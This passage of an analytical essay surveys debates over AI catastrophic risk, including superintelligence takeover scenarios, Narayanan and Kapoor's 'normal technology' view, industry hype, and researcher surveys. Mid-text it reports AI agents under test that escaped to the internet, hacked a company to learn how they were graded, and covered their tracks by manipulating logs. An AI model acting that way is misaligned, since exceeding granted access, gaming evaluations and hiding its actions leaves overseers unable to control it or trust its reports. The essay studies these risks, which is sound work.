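They reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence, by definition, would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks without anyone granting it access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends on the definition. A sceptic can accept that such a system would be unstoppable and still doubt that anyone could build one, or think that a real system would be brilliant at some of these tasks and mediocre at others.

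People could still decide not to build a dangerous AI. To stop in time, they would have to recognise the danger before creating it, and every capable company and government would have to hold back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either would happen. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and researchers still understand little of how the models work. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the largest experiments, no leading company took part. Pinker's advice is sound for any single developer, but it doesn't help much if a rival ignores it.

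The checkpoints argument is also a poor reason for doing nothing. Somebody has to watch for the checkpoints and have the authority to act on what they see, and that is a large part of AI governance. Richards and colleagues may therefore disagree with the people they criticise mainly about when to begin that work.

### Human failings as the real danger

If a catastrophe requires people to miss every opportunity to prevent it, perhaps the danger lies in the people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty:

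1. AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We already have other reasons to reduce them.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Much of this is sensible. Richards and colleagues point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* was a simple program on a tape, and that flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions without being clever. Careless generals and badly tested software are real dangers.

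The problem is the argument's last step, since we may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether every disaster would involve a failing. Several research groups might each act reasonably, yet their combined results could be dangerous. A defender could call this a failure of coordination, and so a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as human frailty, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do with AI.

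### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University offer the most developed alternative to the view that AI is a looming superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that "we're not AI skeptics" and that he is glad people are researching existential threats.

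"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. It argues that adoption is slow, even though invention may be fast. Factories took almost 40 years to benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

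Narayanan and Kapoor analyse the control of AI in terms of power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful because of their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable. Many AI safety researchers assume that highly capable systems will gain power, and so try to give them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead use audits, monitoring, limited access rights and automatic cut-offs to stop the systems from gaining power.

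Companies may not want to keep people so closely involved. In chess, a human partner now adds almost nothing to the machine, and a firm whose staff check every decision could lose to one that lets AI act alone. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that constant human approval tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to less safe methods. They think this happens in few real tasks, and that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. They also make a testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A system that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute the claim about persuasion, because people often donate willingly.

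Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that it may pose no catastrophic risk at all, and that more evidence could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or one, and more measurements showed which. They also think companies would notice a system that misread its instructions long before trusting it with anything important. For example, if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI to catch it.

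However, a risk that is speculative in this sense isn't necessarily small. Astronomers were right to track the asteroid YR4 when its estimated chance of impact was 2%. They could resolve their uncertainty with a telescope, but there might be no decisive evidence that a superintelligence is misaligned until it causes a disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of AI risk. We can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, or the odds in poker from the rules, but for AI we have neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. This is as good a reason to distrust Richards and colleagues when they call extinction "extremely unlikely" as it is to distrust anyone who says the chance is 10%.

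Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should make society better able to absorb harm and recover (resilience) rather than limit who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation). They think limits would concentrate power in a few companies and fail as training becomes cheaper. But they acknowledge that open models and competition, which they recommend if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. The safety of their advice therefore depends on whether their forecast is right, and they tell governments to be ready to change course.

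*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning rather than the advice. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology, because a gradual start could lead to almost any outcome. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson largely accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he does not accept the reassurance about safety, because AI has produced dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee.

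Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. They note that defenders have long had free access to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person. But they say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". A reader could accept their analysis and still be alarmed, because governments have not yet built the protection it relies on.

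### Which premises recent events have weakened

The sceptical argument that AI does little on its own is much harder to maintain now than it was in 2023, when a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that humans still played a central role in the most striking examples of autonomy. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

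The incident also weakens the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. These agents were still being evaluated, and no customer had decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor had described systems that earn access to important decisions by first behaving well in minor ones, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged in 2025 that leading models had shown some deception. It is still reasonable to call deception an engineering problem, but the problem is evidently unsolved.

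The evidence for the checkpoints argument is mixed. People did discover and investigate the attack, as Schmidt expected. But the agents covered their tracks and manipulated logs, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). The newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail or to let outside researchers in. People outside a company can act at a checkpoint only if they know it has arrived.

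They also need a way to act. In 2026 senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in full. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Since these tools still need to be developed, the signatories presumably doubt that the industry could slow down in an orderly way today.

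The incident barely weakens the physical argument. The agents ran on computers that people built and powered, and nothing they did brought a fully automated economy closer. Their goal was to find out how a test worked, which is very different from a goal of removing humanity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune (2026) that the incident doesn't prove AI has become an independent intelligence. Kaplan was also unpersuaded. A worried reader can reply that the agents broke rules in pursuit of a trivial goal, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that more capable agents might do the same with worse results. Both readings fit the facts, because the incident is better evidence about whether AI systems will escape restrictions than about how much damage they could eventually do.

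The argument from human frailty is unaffected, but only because its defenders can blame someone for any failure, in this case the people who designed a leaky test.

### The charge of hype and industry strategy

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to fend off regulation as well as to advertise their products. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies, who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives instead exaggerate future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

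His evidence is mainly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the sentence about extinction and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. He says she pushed to weaken the Act a few months later.

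This sequence would look much the same if nobody had planned it, because ChatGPT had recently alarmed many people who had nothing to sell. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. He himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely, and that executives more probably noticed a powerful story and used it.

The usual reply is that many people who warn about AI have no stake in AI companies, or gave one up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly so he could speak freely. The blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to the writer Ted Chiang, who had traced the worry to Silicon Valley. It credits the idea to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking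 endorsed it before technology billionaires did. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, now runs the Center for Humane Technology. In September 2026 he told NBC that evidence of AI acting autonomously deserved as much attention as intelligence warnings before the 11 September 2001 attacks, The Indian Express reported.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who says that the industry invented the fear, but it doesn't settle whether companies exploit it. A warning that began with sincere philosophers can still be convenient for a chief executive. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* complains that the head of Anthropic predicts a threat to civilisation and then proposes policies fit for "a different world", beginning with transparency laws. He may not fully believe his warnings, or he may believe them and think that stronger laws have no chance of passing. Even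 people with no stake can be wrong, and the reply counts only money from AI companies as a stake. Authors also sell books, campaigners need donations, and scientists who have warned the public have reputations to protect.

Advertising the danger would also be risky for the companies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, drew that conclusion from the year's reports and advised readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to do.

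### Doubt as a political tool

Conversely, people with a stake in AI might encourage doubt about its dangers. The risk researcher Seth Baum examined this possibility in 2018. He defined politicised scepticism as public doubt expressed for some purpose other than understanding the subject better, and contrasted it with the intellectual scepticism that scholarship needs. He took no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

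Baum had two motives in mind. One is profit, as when tobacco and fossil fuel companies insisted that the science was unsettled to avoid regulation. The other is protecting the reputation of a scientific field. AI researchers had made grand promises before, and after a critical report in 1973 the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI. A researcher who remembers such episodes may disown talk of superintelligence so that the next disappointment doesn't discredit everyone else's work, which resembles an attempt to avoid stigma by association.

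In 2018 Baum found only hints of either motive. Sceptics were not paying for advertising campaigns and seldom attacked their opponents personally. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but apologised for it. Baum still thought a campaign of doubt could be very effective, because the people who best understand AI are often those who build it, the uncertainty is unlikely to go away, and some AI companies run the platforms where the public gets its information. Honest academic doubt was also plentiful, and companies could quote it for their own purposes.

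He also foresaw that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. His worry and Kayser-Bril's are compatible, since each could apply to different companies in the same year. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. A listener who discounts one side because of its commercial interests should discount the other too.

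People with an interest in the outcome may still be sincere. Saying one thing in private and another in public is stronger evidence of insincerity. Baum gives the example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company ran publicity campaigns casting doubt on it. An AI company would invite the same suspicion if its staff treated loss of control as a serious problem in internal memos while its lobbyists called it science fiction, or if it promised investors a machine that could do any job but told legislators that it made ordinary software.

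Sincere sceptics should also be able to say what would change their minds. Richards and colleagues name several warning signs, including a fully automated economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor have published predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who doubts for strategic reasons is more likely to ask for stronger proof each time the evidence improves. Honest people also revise their standards, however, so asking for stronger proof does not show that someone is insincere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when AI passes a test, researchers often learn that the test measured less than they had thought.

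Neither test can show whether the doubt is correct, since a lobbyist may be right and an honest scholar may be wrong. People can also come to believe what suits them, in which case their private and public statements will match. Comparing public statements with internal documents probably provides the best evidence available, but outsiders can seldom do this unless a company opens its files, a court orders their release or a whistleblower leaks them.

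## How AI risk has been discussed and dismissed in public since 2014

Many of the arguments for doubting AI risk first reached the public as one-line remarks in interviews. A remark can both criticise a claim and mock the people who make it. It counts as criticism, however rude, if removing the joke leaves a reason that could turn out to be false, and as ridicule if all that remains is that the idea or its believers are silly. By this test, most of the famous dismissals since 2014 were criticism, although several also contained ridicule.

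### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI in the British newspaper The Independent (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They began with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas with Johnny Depp as a rogue AI. They said it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". They were answering the science-fiction objection in advance, although opening with a film also encouraged readers to raise it.

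They argued that no law of physics prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and compared this to replying "OK, call us when you get here" to aliens who had announced that they would arrive in a few decades.

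Some of the press treated Hawking's warning as light entertainment. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* carried the line "Now that's scary" under its headline. This is ridicule, but it is hard to see how it harmed Hawking, who was one of the most famous scientists alive.

In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in the Wall Street Journal that Hawking and Musk had a point, but that the danger they feared was many decades off. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) was more concerned that people were already handing a great deal of control to automated systems. Marcus mocked nobody, but Edge's *The Myth Of AI* called the alarm a "reactionary, perpetual spasm". It argued that both the enthusiasts and the alarmed took it for granted that computers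 would inevitably surpass us.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 he explained in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* why he did not try to stop AI from turning evil: "I don't work on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody can do anything productive about it today.

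Ng mainly questioned whether the work was useful, since a danger can be real but too distant to work on. As evidence that it was distant, he said that translation software had been trained on more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. He inferred that human-level AI would need substantially new ideas. This was a substantive argument, but it looks much weaker now because language models have improved much faster than most researchers expected. Much of the scorn in the article came from the interviewer, who wrote that you could "practically hear him facepalming" at people like Musk and Hawking. The interviewer also noticed that Ng did not answer when asked about the next 40 years.

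Ng stopped giving his reasons as he repeated the line. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him saying at a conference in March 2016 that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng applied the line to "evil superintelligence". The words "killer" and "evil" make the worry sound cartoonish and misdescribe it, because the 2014 warning was about machines that people could not control, whether or not the machines meant any harm. Ng added at the conference that he did not object to people setting up committees to study the question, "but I don't want to be on it", which a student in the audience could have taken as advice not to work on it.

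Yoshua Bengio, who later signed the warnings, said much the same in January 2016. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI could start to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio said that AI wasn't built that way, since a learning system improves slowly, from millions of examples, and only at narrow tasks. He joked that the field should be called "artificial stupidity". Knight then asked whether it felt odd to have to explain that AI wasn't about to take over the world, which implied that the worry was slightly absurd. Bengio agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but said he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

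Bengio based his scepticism on the technology of the day and changed his mind after the technology changed, as we would expect an honest sceptic to do. But he has since said that he also didn't want to think about the danger.

Other researchers expressed concern during the same period. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) told readers of a professional AI newsletter that two years in the field had left him with "a persistent sense of unease". He was a junior researcher at a university in Zurich, far less eminent than Ng, so it was at least possible for someone in his position to say this in print.

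### Yann LeCun's dismissals

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the danger more often than anyone else of his standing. He ran AI research at Facebook, later Meta, from the end of 2013. In February 2016 he posted a solution to the "AI Apocalypse" on Facebook, in tags marking it as not really serious. If somebody built a malevolent general AI, he wrote, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it, and the narrow AI would win because it would not have to spend effort on taking over the world.

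Alongside the joke, LeCun made a serious claim, that a takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", much like building a car with a huge engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered only the serious claim. Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four non-profits named in the 2014 warning. He pointed out that people like him also thought the danger was decades away, and that none of them expected malevolence. He quoted Russell's version of the problem, which doesn't require the system to be evil. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. For example, a system told only to maximise a factory's output might let pollution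 rise without limit, because its objective doesn't include pollution.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), published in Scientific American, addressed motives more directly. It argued that AI has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate because it never had to evolve. This is a good reply to the Terminator films but a weaker one to Russell, who describes a system that does damage without wanting to dominate anybody.

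LeCun's language became harsher in 2023, when many more people took the warnings seriously. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris that June. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he stood by his earlier attacks, including his comparison of the fears to an "apocalyptic cult". By the test above, "cult" is ridicule because it describes the believers, not the machines. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the threat was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

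LeCun gave TIME more reasons for his scepticism than most critics offer. He said that orangutans are clever but have no wish to dominate. He also expected engineers to make AI safe, as they had made airliners safe over decades of careful work, by building in objectives that a system could not violate. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe aviation had killed thousands of passengers. This is the weak point of the comparison, because nobody could learn from an AI accident that killed everyone. LeCun admitted that working at Meta influenced his opinion to some extent.

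According to TIME, for decades people mocked LeCun's own work on neural networks as fantastical, before it became the basis of modern AI.

Such quotations don't show how common stigma was. Reporters choose the sharpest remarks, and other reporters repeat them. LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" appeared in Fortune in June 2023 and again in July in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), so a count of quotations would include his opinion at least twice. The targets were also unusual, since Hawking, Musk and Hinton were among the people least likely to lose a job or a grant because of a joke about them, and 42% of the 119 chief executives surveyed at a Yale summit in the same week as LeCun's Paris remarks said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The quotations don't show how students or junior officials reacted.

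A better method would be to randomly sample articles about AI risk from the same newspapers every year and have readers mark separately whether each one contains an insult and whether it contains a reason. This would measure how often the press printed ridicule. To find out whether the ridicule silenced anyone, researchers would still have to ask the people who might have spoken.

### The pause letter and the Senate hearing of 2023

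In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The first roughly 1,100 signatories included Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and of "loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). It also raised the loss of jobs, a more familiar worry for readers who found those warnings far-fetched.

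People who warned of disaster often used cinematic language themselves, so a journalist who put a killer robot above an article about Musk did not invent the association. Taylor quotes Musk as saying there was a chance AI would "go Terminator", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying the bad case was "lights-out for all of us".

Some of the jokes made in reply contained arguments. On 1 June 2023, two days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, the security expert Bruce Schneier qualified his support for it in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023). He wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements, and quoted a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks said that before anyone builds belligerent superintelligent machines, there will be somewhat less belligerent ones, before those "the really grumpy machines", and before those some that are merely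 annoying. His argument was that dangers will appear gradually and leave people time to respond. Schneier agreed, but still thought that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserved some worry.

In July 2023 Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave evidence to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that people were gripped by "the science-fiction image" of an intelligent device out of control. Politicians often use such a phrase to dismiss a subject, but Blumenthal used it to introduce a call for a regulatory agency. He said that "the future is not science fiction or fantasy", told the witnesses that their views were objective and based on facts, and spoke seriously of human extinction.

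Russell returned to his 2014 analogy about aliens, this time saying that they had emailed humanity and received an out-of-office reply. He added that humanity was now "back in the office" and had read the message. Bengio said that researchers who once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away now thought it might take only a few years. Amodei mentioned that autonomous systems might one day threaten humanity, but focused his short opening remarks on the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons within two or three years. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican present, named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities.

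The senators doubted the remedy but did not ridicule the subject. One said that a pause was not going to happen because companies were in a gold rush. But this was one hearing, held by a subcommittee that had chosen the subject, and a senator who thought it was silly could have stayed away.

### The word "doomer"

The word "doomer" predates the argument about AI, and by 2008 it was in use on internet forums whose members expected society to collapse when oil ran out. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the "Doomer" as a young man who had given up on life, and from 2019 the word spread among people who thought it was too late to stop climate change. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked that attitude as a path to inaction, no better than denial. Because the word already suggested despair when it entered the AI debate, it poorly describes campaigners who want new laws and believe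 they would work.

In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, the technology ethicist Brian Green identifies effective accelerationists, a mostly online group who want AI built as quickly as possible, as a main source of talk about "doomers". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" sets out much of what they believe. Green calls the word "a group signifier", which speakers use to show that they are accelerationists and that the target is on the other side. The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who studied AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, said he had never heard one of them call themselves a doomer. Some people in those circles did use the word among themselves, but as shorthand for a group of views.

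According to Kaplan, accelerationists believe that even human extinction caused by AI would be good, because intelligence itself would advance. Unlike sceptics about extinction, people who hold this view accept that it could happen. They disagree with the "doomers" about whether it would be bad, so evidence that AI is dangerous wouldn't settle the dispute.

Nick Clegg, at Meta, had complained about speculative predictions without calling anyone a doomer. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, did use the word, writing on social media in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading models had stayed close to one another in ability, with none racing ahead. That claim can be checked, but a senior official's use of the label may make it more damaging to be called a doomer, at least for someone who hopes to work in the administration.

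The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* argues that the label turns a belief into an identity. People who think AI is likely to go badly then have a side to defend, which makes it harder for them to change their minds when the evidence changes. The post also reports that people at a party disagreed about how pessimistic somebody had to be to count as a doomer. This vagueness would make it hard to measure stigma by counting the word in newspapers, because the total would include insults, neutral shorthand and articles about the climate.

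The label "doomer" can also create stigma by association, linking peaceful people to violent ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack as inspired by the same "doomer" canon that led Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Some opponents of AI with no connection to the safety movement celebrated it, while people inside the movement rebuked it. Someone who knows only that "doomers" were involved would miss this difference.

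### AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful policing, also dismiss warnings of extinction, but for different reasons. Unlike accelerationists, who want fewer restrictions on AI, they generally want more. Many hold the distraction hypothesis, the view that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. The title of a 2023 editorial in Nature expressed this view with a call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

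Some critics say the evidence is poor. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told TechTarget that people jump to the conclusion that AI will destroy us without thinking enough about how it would happen. Researchers who are worried about AI risk can answer both criticisms by describing how it would happen.

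Others criticise the backgrounds and beliefs of the people who worry about AI risk. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, has said that they tend to be white, male and wealthy. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear to a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies, an acronym for a group including transhumanism, the wish to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should be a moral priority. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

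Chowdhury's remark is relevant to which problems get attention, because a rich person may well overlook harms that fall on the poor. But a person's wealth doesn't affect whether a superintelligence could escape control. Studying the history of an idea can also reveal assumptions worth testing, but using the label "TESCREAL" to dismiss an argument without examining it is stigma by association.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy make a more careful version of this case in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how four of the community's activities sustain AI safety: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research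 papers, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and ends up at a company that builds large language models. The student is sincere at every step, but the same community has supplied the question, the reading, the career and the audience for the student's conclusions. If ten such people say the risk is high, an outsider has good reason to give this less weight than ten independent judgements. The same is true to some degree of any research field, including AI ethics, which Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out. They also do not try to establish whether the community's predictions are correct.

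The separation from universities may have made outsiders more suspicious. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases for papers on AI and existential risk, found 233, and judged 81 to be relevant. They criticise these papers for making bold claims with little support and for describing machines as if they were people. According to one paper, AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

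This is fair criticism of those papers, but a weaker objection to the field, because the review excluded the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. Russell's argument about neglected variables, for example, does not require a machine to be aware of anything. Bareis and colleagues also write that Andreessen helped move concern about existential risk to the centre of US policy, which is hard to reconcile with his accelerationism.

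AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own camp. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. The gap may be narrower than these numbers suggest, because 51% of the same authors had used terms from both fields.

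Two groups of researchers can also work apart without hostility because one studies mathematics and the other studies institutions. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship and did not measure hostility. Their yearly totals show that the two fields together grew from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so any stigma did not prevent output from more than tripling.

Ethics researchers and sceptics of AI risk have faced dismissal too. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers who find ethics research too vague to use, because they can't work out from a call for "justice" what to change in a model. Sceptics inside the safety community can also suffer for their views. Two researchers who published a critique of the methods of existential risk studies said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that people had argued about whether funders would turn against them.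 This is their own testimony, as is most of the evidence that researchers worried about AI suffered for their views, but the losses they describe are more concrete than any that Hawking or Musk is known to have suffered for their warnings.

### Superintelligence in ordinary political language

In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors urged readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and two years later Ng used "superintelligence" to set up a joke. By late 2026 the heads of AI laboratories and of governments were using the word openly. Sceptics had also begun to receive insults, as people who warned about AI risk already did. In 2026 The Nation told readers that time had run out for "AI risk deniers", a label that, like "doomer", lumps very different people together. It covers both scholars who publish testable predictions and people who have never considered the question.

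Talking about superintelligence can become respectable before worrying about it does. A president may describe it as a prize to win before a rival country does, and a company as its next product. A government or company employee who says that people might lose control of it could still be called a doomer.

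## What surveys of researchers and the public show

Surveys show that many AI researchers and most Americans regard a catastrophe caused by AI as a real possibility, although few in either group seem to treat it as their main worry. Newspaper quotations record only what prominent people are willing to tell a reporter, while surveys also include people no reporter would call, and their answers are usually anonymous.

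### What researchers know about AI safety

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree so widely about catastrophe. He recruited mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of a safety fellowship. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

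Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because a person can think that the press exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

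Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the concept better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). He found a similar pattern for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

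A correlation of −0.23 is weak, since it means that familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (the square of −0.23). It may also come largely from the safety researchers, who numbered no more than about ten. They knew the vocabulary of their field and firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Including such a group would make familiarity correlate with concern even if learning the vocabulary had never changed anyone's mind. Calculating the correlation among the academics alone would be a fairer test.

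Field's data don't show that unfamiliarity with AI safety causes doubt, because people who already doubt a danger have little reason to read about it, as the first section noted. A sceptic could make the same kind of inference from the finding that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and conclude that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Most safety researchers would rightly say that this doesn't follow.

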